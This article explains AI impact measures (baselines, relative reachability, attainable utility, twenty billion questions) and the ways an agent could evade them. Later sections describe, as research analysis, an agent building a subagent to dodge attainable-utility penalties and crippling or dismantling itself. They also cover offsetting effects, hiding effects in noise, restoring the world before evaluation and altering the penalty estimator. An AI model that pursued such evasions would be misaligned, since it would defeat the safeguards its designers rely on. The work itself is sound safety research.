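# Non-indexical impact measures for AI agents and the ways an agent can get round them

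## What is an impact measure, and what makes one non-indexical?

An impact measure is a rule that scores how far an AI agent has changed the world compared with some reference course of events. Designers weight this score and subtract it from the agent's task reward, so an agent that does the task and leaves the rest of the world roughly alone gets more reward than one that does the same task but changes much else. A non-indexical impact measure scores changes in the world, whoever causes them, and does not depend on what the agent is able to do. Most of the work on such measures consists of definitions, arguments and experiments in toy grid worlds a few squares across.

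An impact measure is an attempt to stop an AI agent from causing harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal, without listing every harm it must avoid. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) illustrates the problem with two simple goals, "make paperclips" and "filter spam in this account". A weak system would pursue these goals roughly as people meant them, by improving a production line or sorting messages. A very powerful one could instead seize the Earth's resources to make paperclips, or end spam by shutting down the internet. Its reward depends only on paperclips or spam, so any other damage it does doesn't reduce its reward. The standard remedy is to write prohibitions into the goal, but the list grows with the agent's power: no killing, then no imprisoning, then no reducing people's happiness or perceived liberty.

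Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's overall goal as

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility function for the task, which goes up as the agent makes paperclips or catches spam. R is the score from the impact measure, and μ sets how much task reward is subtracted for each unit of impact. The agent maximises U, which is u minus the penalty μR.

Armstrong and Levinstein also require u to have an upper bound that the agent can get close to fairly easily, and R to have no upper bound. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing gives u = 0 and R = 0. Then any plan with R above 1/μ scores worse than doing nothing, however well it serves the task. If u had no upper bound, making enough paperclips could outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. Even with the bound, the penalty protects only against damage that R measures.

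Choosing μ is harder. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the balance with two household tasks. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, since breaking it saves only a few steps, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the penalty should not stop it. The same μ has to work in both cases. The obvious procedure, described in Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), is to start with a μ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent completes the task. This works if some range of values makes the agent both useful and safe, and if people can tell when they have left that range. Naiff and Goel think neither is guaranteed.

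### Deviation measure and baseline

R has two parts, which Krakovna and colleagues separate because designers can choose them independently. One is the baseline, the state of the world that serves for comparison. The other is the deviation measure, which says how different the actual state is from the baseline. With s for the actual state and s′ for the baseline,

R = d(s; s′)

where d is the deviation measure. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the comparison to the whole future at once. Krakovna and colleagues compute it afresh at every time step and subtract it from that step's reward.

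Two of the three common baselines depend on a null action, or "noop" (often written ∅), in which the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

Suppose a family switches on a household robot at noon to wash the dishes. At 12:20 the family eats the cake that was on the kitchen table. The robot finishes the dishes by 12:40, and in its last move before 1:00 it knocks over a vase. The comparison table shows how the kitchen at 1:00 differs from each baseline.

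| | Cake | Dishes | Vase | Differences from the actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | eaten | clean | broken | |
| Starting-state baseline | whole | dirty | intact | cake, dishes, vase |
| Fixed inaction baseline | eaten | dirty | intact | dishes, vase |
| Stepwise baseline | eaten | clean | intact | vase |

The starting-state baseline is the kitchen as it was at noon. With this baseline, the measure penalizes the robot when the family eats the cake, which gives the robot a reason to keep them away from it. Researchers call this interference.

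The fixed inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would now be had the robot done nothing since noon. The family would have eaten the cake anyway, so the missing cake adds nothing to the penalty. The clean dishes still count, and the robot can lower its penalty by dirtying them again after it has collected its reward, which is known as offsetting. "Done nothing" also has two readings. Krakovna and colleagues have the agent take the null action at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the agent was never switched on. Its start signal runs through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, and the baseline is the range of worlds in which the signal failed. The two readings can give different baselines because, as Armstrong and Levinstein concede, people whose machine fails to start will probably press the switch again.

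The stepwise baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had made all its earlier moves but done nothing on its last one. This baseline already includes the clean dishes, so the broken vase is the only difference between it and the actual kitchen. If the robot then does nothing for one more step, the new baseline includes the broken vase too, and no difference is left. The robot is therefore penalized for each effect only once, when it causes it.

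Applying the penalty only once makes slow effects hard to catch. If the robot puts an empty pan on a lit stove, the kitchen one step later looks almost the same as it would have without the pan. The usual fix is a rollout, which projects both states into the future under a fixed policy, normally the null action repeated. The pan burns in only one of the projections. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted sum over all later steps. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare the two projections at a single later moment, which is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after it.

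Turner and colleagues also describe the assumption behind each baseline about how the world comes to be in a good state. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people have already arranged as they want it. The fixed inaction baseline fits one that people and natural processes would arrange well if the agent did nothing. The stepwise baseline fits one that people keep rearranging in response to what the agent does.

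The null action is not always harmless either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means a crash. If the measure compares outcomes with that crash, it does not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "follow the road" as a better default, but add that such defaults are hard to define without tailoring them to the task.

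### Facts about the world and facts about one agent

The table in the kitchen example used the simplest deviation measure, a count of the facts that differ. Those facts are all about the kitchen, so the count doesn't depend on what the robot could do next.

Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "non-indexical" in February 2020 in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one of a series of online posts about agents that build other agents. In linguistics, an indexical is a word such as "I" or "here", whose reference changes with the speaker. Similarly, an impact measure is indexical if its deviation measure refers to what this particular agent could achieve, and non-indexical if its deviation measure refers only to facts about the world. Armstrong's example of a non-indexical measure is twenty billion questions, from his earlier paper with Levinstein, which compares the values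 of a vast number of varied world variables. The term is not widely used, though Naiff and Goel adopt it in a short passage that follows Armstrong. Turner and colleagues had already drawn nearly the same distinction, between changes to features of the state and changes to the agent's ability to pursue goals.

Suppose an agent moves around a small grid that contains a red button. Whether the button has been pressed is a fact about the world, while whether the agent could press it within two moves is a fact about that agent. If a press is worth 1 and each move of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, the ability to press the button is worth 0.81 to an agent two moves away and 0.729 to an agent three moves away. An indexical measure can register a step back from two moves to three as a change of 0.081. A non-indexical measure that records only whether the button has been pressed does not change.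 If a second robot that the agent cannot command is placed beside the button, the value of the agent's own ability stays the same. If that robot then presses the button, the non-indexical measure changes exactly as it would if the agent had pressed it.

Attainable utility and relative reachability are the two best-known indexical measures. In *Appendix*, a post with a worked example, Armstrong gives the intuition behind attainable utility: an agent that gains power becomes better able to reach many different goals, so a sudden jump in what it could achieve is a sign that its power has grown. The designer picks a set of n auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, slightly simplified,

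d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

Vᵢ(s) is the most reward of type i, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect from state s onwards if it pursued only that reward. For each reward, the formula takes the absolute difference in Vᵢ between the baseline state and the actual state, then averages these differences. The measure refers to the agent because Vᵢ is a maximum over all the policies this agent might follow. Rewriting the auxiliary rewards does not remove that reference. A reward that counts a press of the red button by any robot does not single out this agent, but Vᵢ is still the most of that reward that this agent could bring about.

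Turner and colleagues, who proposed the measure, wrote it in terms of actions:

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of reward i the agent would collect if it took action a in state s and pursued reward i as well as possible from then on. The second term replaces a with the null action, so this version uses the stepwise baseline. Dividing the sum by the agent's total ability after the null action stops the arbitrary size of the rewards from mattering, and a weight on the result plays the same role as μ. A standard learning algorithm provably settles on stable values under this penalty, but the evidence that the resulting behaviour is cautious comes only from a handful of small gridworlds. In one of them, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

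Relative reachability replaces goals with states. Write reach(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y: 1 if it is already there, less the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never arrive. For a world with m possible states, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues is

d(s; s′) = (1/m) Σ max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

with the sum running over every state y. It is the average loss of reachability relative to the baseline. Take a room with two vases that the agent can break but not mend, leave aside where the agent stands, and ignore delay. There are four possible states. With both vases intact the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase it can reach two, a loss of 2/4, and after it breaks both it can reach one, a loss of 3/4. A cruder measure that considers only whether the agent can still return to the baseline would give the maximum score of 1 in both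 cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other. "Reachable" here means reachable by this agent, under its own best policy. That clause makes the measure indexical.

Relative reachability counts only losses, because of the "max(…, 0)" in its formula, whereas attainable utility counts both losses and gains. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains because of shutdown. An agent that hides from the people who want to switch it off keeps more ability than it would have had after shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to this. Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice as a separate setting that a designer could reverse in either measure. They write both measures as a weighted sum of differences in some value V between the two states. If V stands for the air pressure in a city instead of an agent's best achievable reward, the same sum becomes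 non-indexical.

### The agent in the baseline

These definitions of "indexical" cover only the deviation measure. The baseline can also refer to the agent, and in most proposals it does. Twenty billion questions is non-indexical because its variables don't mention the agent, yet Armstrong and Levinstein compare those variables with their values in a world where nobody switched the AI on.

How much this matters depends on the baseline. The starting-state baseline refers to the agent only to fix a date. The fixed inaction baseline also refers to the agent, but once the agent has begun work, nothing it does can change what would have happened without it, and *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* relies on this independence. The stepwise baseline, however, starts from a state the agent has already helped to produce and then changes one of the agent's actions, so in the kitchen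 example, the robot's clean dishes became part of the standard for judging the robot.

In his series, Armstrong asked which impact measures fail when an agent builds a second agent, and sorted the answers mainly by measure. Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the relative reachability paper, commented that he should separate the effect of the baseline from that of the deviation measure, since the stepwise baseline is itself indexed on the agent, as his own text implied. She suspected that twenty billion questions would have the same problem if paired with that baseline. Armstrong replied in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, where he accepts that the baseline matters and argues that the deviation measure matters too.

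## How does a non-indexical measure turn changes in the world into a penalty?

Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions" measure compares two probability distributions over possible worlds, one for the case where the AI starts up and one for the case where it doesn't. The penalty is high if some kind of world is much more likely in one case than in the other. They argue for the measure but give no experiment, and no theorem about how an agent under this penalty would behave.

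### The wire

Armstrong and Levinstein use X for the event that the start signal gets through its unreliable wire and switches the AI on, and ¬X ("not X") for the event that the signal fails. P(A|X) is the probability of an outcome A given that the AI started, and P(A|¬X) is its probability given that the AI did not. The AI estimates both probabilities with its own model of the world.

The wire gives "the AI was never switched on" a definite physical meaning. Designers can make signal failures as rare as they like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how often its condition holds. If the signal fails once in a million starts, P(A|¬X) is the chance of A within those failures.

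Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed room, to hide whether it has started rather than to confine it. If people could see that it had started, their reactions would make the X worlds differ from the ¬X worlds even if the AI then did nothing. In *Reduced impact AI*, an online post from 2013, Armstrong imagines the press recording the launch and people tweeting about it. With the room closed, any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions.

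Conditional probabilities reflect what X is evidence for as well as what X causes. Suppose the wire fails more often in thunderstorms. Storms are then more common among the ¬X worlds, and the comparison counts the better weather under X as impact, though the AI did not cause it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this problem, which a causal counterfactual would avoid, but keep ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

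### Sorting worlds into cells

A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so every fully described world is impossible under either X or ¬X. A direct comparison of the two cases therefore shows no overlap, whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by ignoring most of the detail, which they call coarse graining.

They start with a long list of variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The values of all the variables in a world form its world vector, V, with continuous quantities rounded into bins. Two worlds with the same vector belong to the same cell, and the measure treats them as the same world. The penalty is

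R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all cells. Suppose the list has only two variables, whether the pressure in Dhaka is high or low and whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down. That makes four cells. Say each has probability 0.25 under ¬X. Under X, the AI's trading raises "high pressure, market up" to 0.40 and lowers "high pressure, market down" to 0.10, while the other two cells stay at 0.25. The largest difference is 0.15, so R = 0.15.

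If the penalty covered only two variables, an AI could take over most of the world without changing either. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want millions or billions of variables, as varied as possible, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing at least one. A harmful plan would have to satisfy every constraint at once, and they conjecture that the difficulty of finding one grows fairly quickly as variables are added. They also concede that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it wanted, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains control.

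The variables don't need careful definitions. The closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange can be defined as the output of one particular wire. In worlds with no exchange, that wire carries noise or nothing, but the noise still sorts worlds into cells. Nobody has to measure the variables either, since the AI only needs to estimate their probabilities. Being able to define the variables loosely is the main advantage over writing prohibitions into the goal, where a word such as "liberty" has to be defined exactly right.

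The list of variables can't be arbitrary, though. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A commenter in an online thread, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, raises the same problem with heat dissipation and the positions of air molecules, which could swamp everything people care about. An agent that cannot perceive air molecules would avoid part of this problem, because it would not distinguish between worlds that differ only in where the molecules are. In twenty billion questions, the designers decide which differences to ignore when they choose the variables, so their choice involves some judgement about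 what matters to people.

The list has to exclude variables that are too closely tied to X. The paper's example is the AI's own electricity use, which differs between X and ¬X whatever the AI decides, so including it would penalize the AI for running at all. The whole county's electricity use can be included if the AI's share is too small to detect against ordinary variation.

### Why the measure compares probabilities and not outcomes

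Almost any action changes a great deal in the long run. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. It serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter then chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The outcome changes greatly, but nobody would call making breakfast high-impact, since any small event could have decided an election that close.

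The formula handles this case because it uses probabilities estimated in advance. Before breakfast, the AI cannot predict how the apricots will affect the voter. It gives Alice a 50% chance under both X and ¬X, so the difference is zero. If it knew the voter well enough to raise Alice's chance to 90% by its choice of fruit, the difference for that variable would be 0.4.

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier online post that introduced the measure as "Twenty (million) questions", Armstrong has the AI estimate the two probabilities first and then subtract them. The order matters because an AI that estimated the size of the difference directly could reason that starting up will surely move a hurricane somewhere, and conclude that its impact is large without knowing where the hurricane will go. With separate estimates, each town's chance of a hurricane is about the same whether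 or not the AI starts up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, doubted in the comments on that post that this was enough. He argued that physics is so unstable that even the firing of transistors inside the AI leads to larger and larger effects. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, answered that such effects change what happens without changing its probability. He compared a hurricane that depends on a million small events to whether the number of heads in a million coin tosses is odd or even. Turning over one coin always changes the answer, but as long as at least one other coin is fair and unseen, the chance of "odd" stays at 50%.

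Another commenter pointed out that some large effects are predictable. For example, researchers might ask an AI whether a certain computer program ever halts. The AI sees that a "yes" would prove a theorem, which would lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Christiano's coins don't help here, because the AI can foresee the chain of consequences. So only effects that the AI cannot predict escape the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as an advantage, since it helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But it also means that the same action can get a higher penalty as the AI becomes better at forecasting. An AI can also use unpredictable systems to hide effects it intends.

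### Testing the formula with numbers

Simple yes/no variables show how the formula behaves. The calculations that follow are added illustrations and do not come from the paper.

In a world described by 31 variables, thirty could be fair coins under both X and ¬X. The last variable, which might record whether a city is still standing, is certain to be "yes" under ¬X, when the AI stays off, and certain to be "no" under X, because of what the AI does. Each case has 2³⁰ possible cells, each with probability 2⁻³⁰, and the last place is always "yes" under ¬X and "no" under X. No cell is possible in both cases, so the two distributions are as far apart as they can be. Yet the difference for any single cell is only 2⁻³⁰, so R is about one in a billion.

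This happens because the formula takes a maximum. The difference between two probabilities can never be greater than the larger of them, and every unpredictable variable that the AI leaves alone splits the cells further and makes each one less likely. Each extra fair coin halves R. Lengthening the list can therefore make the measure weaker, although it was meant to make it stricter. R also lacks the unlimited range that Armstrong and Levinstein ask for, since a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the task is worth at most 1, μ would have to be above a billion before the penalty for losing the city exceeded the task's maximum value.

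They do say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well. An obvious candidate is total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all cells and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the city example, it is 1. Armstrong's earlier post used this sum without the half, so that version passes a test that the published formula fails.

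Total variation has the opposite fault, because many tiny changes can bring it close to its maximum of 1. Suppose the AI shifts the chance of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.501 for each of n independent variables. The distance is 0.001 for one variable, about 0.68 for a million, and above 0.99 for ten million.

The number of "yes" answers among a million variables shows why. The expected count is 500,000 if the AI stays off (¬X) and 501,000 if it starts (X), with a standard deviation of about 500 in both cases. The probability of a count above 500,500 is about 16% under ¬X and 84% under X, and the difference is the total variation distance. No single variable has changed noticeably, but someone who knew the count could guess correctly about 84% of the time whether the AI was on. With the billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein want, a trivial change to all of them would bring the distance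 close to its maximum, and destroying a city could add almost nothing.

In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong describes the penalty differently, as the difference in the expected values of many variables. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected value of the variable for the city falls from 1 to 0, a difference of 1. For each of the million nudged variables, the difference is 0.001. If the penalty is the largest difference, it is 1 for the lost city and 0.001 for the nudges, which is sensible in both cases. If the penalty is the average difference, losing one city among a million variables gives a penalty of one millionth.

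A penalty based only on the expected value of each variable doesn't detect changes in how the variables are correlated. Suppose an AI makes 31 fair coins always land the same way, all heads half the time and all tails the other half. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the expected value of each coin is still 0.5. If an AI did the same to the world's banks, so that they all prospered or all failed together, it would change the economy a great deal without changing the average outcome for any bank.

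| What the AI changes | Largest difference for a cell | Total variation | Largest difference in an expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain variable reversed, 30 coins left alone | 0.000000001 | 1 | 1 |
| A million coins moved from 0.5 to 0.501 | almost 0 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| 31 independent coins made to land the same way | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0 |

The published formula does best on the coins that land together, because in that case the AI has made two particular cells very likely. In general, it gives a high score to an AI that forces the whole list into a predictable state and a low score to one that does a single terrible thing in an otherwise unpredictable world.

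Total variation also ignores how bad a change is. A comment on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, another post in the same line of work, warns that measures based on the overlap between distributions give a low score to a small probability of a huge impact. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone has a total variation of at most 0.001, the same as changing a coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.501. Comparing expected values works better if the variable is a quantity. With eight billion people alive, that plan lowers the expected population by eight million. But then someone has to decide how to weigh a change in population against a change in air pressure in Dhaka, and Armstrong's one-sentence description gives no rule for this.

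Naiff and Goel's version shows how easily a reformulation changes the measure. They replace the cells with a list of numerical features and take the expected value of the largest difference between the actual and baseline features. In the example with 30 fair coins, suppose the coins fall independently in the actual and baseline worlds. At least one coin will almost certainly differ, so the expected largest difference is almost exactly 1 even if the AI has changed nothing. This is the hurricane problem again, because the formula subtracts before it averages. Naiff and Goel say elsewhere in their review that a measure should consider only predictable impact, but this formula does so only if the same chance events occur in both worlds.

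### Measuring how much it matters that the AI was on

Armstrong and Levinstein propose three alternatives to counting cells. One starts from the thought that if an AI has a high impact, knowing whether it was switched on tells you more about the future than most other facts do. To make this precise, they take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible futures in its own way, and a large set of background facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X. The penalty is

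R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|

where E is the expected value and the maximum runs over every utility function u′ in the set and every selection S of the background facts. The facts are there because effects can cancel on average. Suppose an AI would make a country much richer if one party won the next election and equally poorer if the other did. With even odds, the expected change in wealth is zero, but given either result it is large.

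The importance measure resembles attainable utility, which is the best that one agent could achieve by the standard of u′. But E(u′|S, X) is the expected value of u′ whoever brings it about, so the importance measure is non-indexical.

The measure's weakness is that if its set of utility functions leaves out something people care about, the AI can damage that thing without penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI, or another superintelligence, select a class of functions likely to include real human preferences, but then the penalty is only as good as that selection. They would add many other functions as a safeguard. However, when the penalty is the maximum difference across the set, one eccentric function can determine it, such as one based on the position of a single pebble. Multiplying any function by a thousand also multiplies its differences by a thousand, so the designers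 need to put the functions on a common scale.

The formula doesn't compare X with other facts, although that was the original idea. *The mathematics of reduced impact* shows why the comparison is hard. The name of the next US president seems more important than the name of a plant in Armstrong's garden. But the two are equally important to someone who wants to track every particle, because the plant's influence soon spreads over the whole planet.

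Armstrong also considered whether X changes which facts are important. If nobody builds an AI, the election result matters more than whether a complicated pattern of lights and sounds can hack a human mind. For an AI that plans to take over before the election, whether the pattern works matters more. He thought a penalty on such reversals could be very powerful, but he did not find a definite formula.

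### Measuring how easily someone could detect the AI later

If a man lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of him remains, he probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to the AI. They take a slice of the future, such as everything that exists 50 years from now, and ask whether an ideal reasoner with all the data in that slice could tell X from ¬X. No such reasoner exists, so the AI has to estimate what a version of itself with unlimited computing power would conclude.

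An ideal reasoner might always find some trace, however careful the AI had been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give the reasoner a random sample of the data and look for the smallest share, ρ, at which the evidence becomes clear. They set the threshold at an expected likelihood ratio above 10, meaning that the sampled data are on average more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A tiny sample is enough to detect an AI that has rebuilt the planet, because it leaves traces everywhere, while detecting one that has made a few paperclips should take much more data.

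As printed, the formula sets R equal to this smallest share, so the AI that is hardest to detect gets the largest penalty. A designer would have to reverse the scale, for instance by using 1 − ρ.

Because the threshold uses an average, an AI that leaves one tiny trace can get nearly the same score as the AI that rebuilt the planet. Suppose the only trace is an engraved metal plate buried in a desert, and finding it would make the data a million times as probable under X as under ¬X. A sample of one hundred-thousandth of the data has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the plate. By a rough calculation, which again is not in the paper, the expected ratio is about 11: roughly 1 from the samples that miss the plate, plus 10 from the rare ones that include it. The median ratio would separate the two AIs, since most small samples miss the plate.

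The choice of date also leaves a gap. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* objected that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. A reply in the same discussion said the AI would then have to recreate the people, with false memories, and the art and engineering of those 49 years. It would also have to overtake the light that had already left the solar system. The reply proposed thickening the slice to cover a stretch of time and including more precise data from far away. These changes make concealment harder, but nobody has shown that they make it impossible.

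### Comparing the shapes of the two futures

The last of the alternatives compares only the shapes of the two distributions and ignores what the worlds contain. Without a powerful AI, the probability is spread over many different outcomes. A powerful AI that pursues one goal would concentrate the probability on the few outcomes that serve it. A designer could therefore compare the averages, the variances or the number of peaks, and penalize the AI if they differ.

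Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a probability distribution that has the right shape but covers the wrong outcomes. For example, even odds between two ordinary election results have the same shape as even odds between two designs of paperclip factory covering the Earth. Quantities such as the variance also depend on the distance between worlds, which can be defined in many ways.

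The standard tool for comparing distributions, Kullback-Leibler divergence, does not work here. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

with the sum running over all worlds w. If P gives some world a positive probability and Q gives it zero, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. X and ¬X guarantee this, because the worlds in which the signal fails have a total probability of 1 given ¬X and 0 given X. The divergence is therefore infinite for every AI, including one that does nothing at all. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded alternatives from a family called Bregman divergences, but they do not test any of them.

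*The mathematics of reduced impact* includes a related measure, the amount of extra information needed to describe the future with the AI once the future without it is known. Armstrong found that this has a problem too, because the shortest description of the future with the AI might be the AI's source code and the fact that it was switched on, which can be short however much damage the AI does.

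## Does handing the work to a second agent escape the penalty?

An agent can hand its task to a subagent, a second agent that it builds or programs. With the fixed inaction baseline, this does not lower the penalty from a non-indexical measure, because the measure depends only on what has happened in the world. Attainable utility, by contrast, depends on what one particular agent could achieve, and Armstrong showed with small worked examples that an agent can avoid most of the penalty by building a subagent.

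### The same events cost the same

At each moment the penalty is d(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. The actual state includes everything the subagent has done. The baseline contains no subagent, and neither the agent nor the subagent can change it afterwards. If the subagent knocks over a vase, the vase is broken in s and intact in s′, just as if the agent had knocked it over. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that it makes no difference whether the subagent is independent or an extension of the agent. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds however clever or disobedient the subagent is.

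Write h for a whole course of events, from the agent's first step to its last. The agent's score is

u(h) − μC(h), where C(h) = Σ d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

and the sum runs over all time steps t. Nothing in C(h) refers to who acted. A subagent can add new courses of events for the agent to choose from, but it can't make any of them cheaper.

Suppose a large robot has to fetch a tool from a greenhouse and would break six panes of glass on the way in. Instead, it builds a small robot that fits through the door and breaks none. If each broken pane adds 1 to the penalty, the penalty for the glass falls from 6 to 0, but only because the six panes are still whole. If the small robot broke six panes, the penalty would still be 6.

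A subagent can also make worse outcomes possible. If it is faster or cleverer than its builder, it may find a way to do the task that hardly changes the listed variables but ruins something that is not on the list. The measure would also miss this damage if the agent caused it alone, but the agent might not have been able to. Armstrong notes a similar case, in which the agent builds a subagent far away, outside the area the variables cover. He adds that the agent would have the same reason to go there itself.

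A non-indexical measure also doesn't forbid building the subagent. Building it adds to the penalty only as far as it changes a listed variable, for instance by using metal or electricity that the list covers.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the comparison continues for as long as the subagent acts. If the designers end the comparison at noon, a subagent that starts work at 12:01 adds nothing to the penalty. All delayed effects raise this problem, and a long enough rollout would include the subagent's work too.

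The second condition is that someone computes the penalty honestly. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI computes R itself. An AI that rewrote its own code could change how it estimates the probabilities, and the rewritten AI would in effect be a successor it had built. They aren't fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions had at least as low an impact. They want the estimates defined abstractly, because if the definition were "the output of that box over there", the AI could change the estimates by altering the box.

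Penalizing the agent for everything that follows from its actions may also be too simple. A reader of Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. A non-indexical measure with the fixed inaction baseline would penalize Alice regardless of Carl's age, because if she had done nothing, Carl would not exist and the vase would be intact.

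That answer is right for a robot and its subagent, but doubtful when the second agent is a person who freely responds to something the robot did. The reader concluded that robust measures would have to encode a lot about their particular environment. Alex Turner, the first author of the attainable utility paper, disagreed, replying that simple measures already scale to complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction in impact measurement.

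### The teleporter corridor

*Appendix* shows how an agent can use delegation to get round the attainable utility penalty. A robot stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end, and its task reward is 1 when a robot stands on that button. The wall has an alcove every three squares, one or two squares deep, with a glowing square at the back. A robot that steps on a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. This ability represents becoming very powerful, which the designers want to prevent.

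They use a single auxiliary reward, which the robot would get for standing on a red button somewhere else. It can reach the red button only by teleporting, so its ability to get there shows how close it is to a teleporter. If the nearest teleporter is k moves away, the robot needs k moves to reach it and one more to teleport. With a discount γ for each move of delay, and a value of 1 for the red button, the ability is worth

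V = γᵏ⁺¹

The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Nothing else in the corridor moves, so in the fixed inaction baseline it stands there for ever. With a discount of 0.9, the values are:

| Moves to the nearest teleporter | Value of the ability | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| 2 (start) | 0.729 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6561 | 0.0729 |

Attainable utility penalizes both gains and losses, so the robot is penalized whenever it is more or less than two moves from the nearest teleporter. With μ at 100, a single time step one move from a teleporter adds a penalty of 8.1, while the blue button is worth at most 1. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter. If that takes 40 moves, the blue button is worth 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. The measure slows the robot down but also keeps it away from the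 teleporters.

Now suppose robot parts are within reach. The robot stays two moves from the teleporter and assembles a subagent on the square beside it. Throughout construction, the robot's own quickest route to the red button is still through the teleporter, so the value stays at 0.729 and the penalty at zero. The finished subagent walks to the teleporter in two moves and jumps to the blue button on the third. If construction takes 10 moves, the subagent reaches the button on move 13, and the reward is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. Building the subagent is worthwhile whenever the walk would take over three moves longer than construction.

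The agent ends up with a robot that works for its goal and can teleport anywhere without penalty. A reader asked how the agent could earn a reward when the subagent was on the blue button. Armstrong answered that the reward is for having any robot on the button. If the agent itself had to be there, the subagent could suitably cripple it and then carry it to the button.

Once the subagent can teleport, it also has to keep the agent's measured ability at 0.729. If it obeyed every request, the agent could ask for an immediate trip to the red button, which would raise the value of its ability. In Armstrong's solution, the subagent commits to taking the agent to the red button two moves after the agent asks, and never sooner. If asking takes one move, the button is three moves away and the ability is still worth 0.729. The subagent can then dismantle the agent, provided the agent can still ask.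 The agent never asks, but the measure counts what it could do. If the penalty applied only to gains, the subagent could dismantle the agent without making any commitment.

### The same corridor under a non-indexical measure

A non-indexical measure for this corridor could record whether any robot has used a teleporter and whether any robot has stood on the red button. In the baseline, no robot has done either. This measure is an added illustration, not Armstrong's.

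If teleporter use is on the list, the agent gets the same penalty whether it or its subagent uses a teleporter. With μ at 100 and each changed fact counting as 1, the penalty is 100 for every later time step, so the agent walks. It can walk in a straight line, because being near a teleporter changes nothing on the list.

If only the red button is on the list, the agent doesn't need a subagent. It walks to the teleporter, jumps to the blue button on its third move, and collects 0.729. Nobody has touched the red button, so the penalty is zero.

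| Measure | The agent uses a teleporter | The subagent uses a teleporter |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, with the red button as auxiliary goal | penalized | not penalized |
| Non-indexical, teleporter use on the list | penalized | penalized |
| Non-indexical, only the red button on the list | not penalized | not penalized |

A measure can therefore treat both robots alike and still be far too lenient. Attainable utility does better in one respect. A loosely related goal was enough to reveal the agent's growing power, so the designers didn't have to know that teleporters were dangerous, or even that they existed. A non-indexical measure works only if the dangerous step disturbs something on its list, and even a very long list doesn't guarantee that.

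### What a penalty on one agent implies for two

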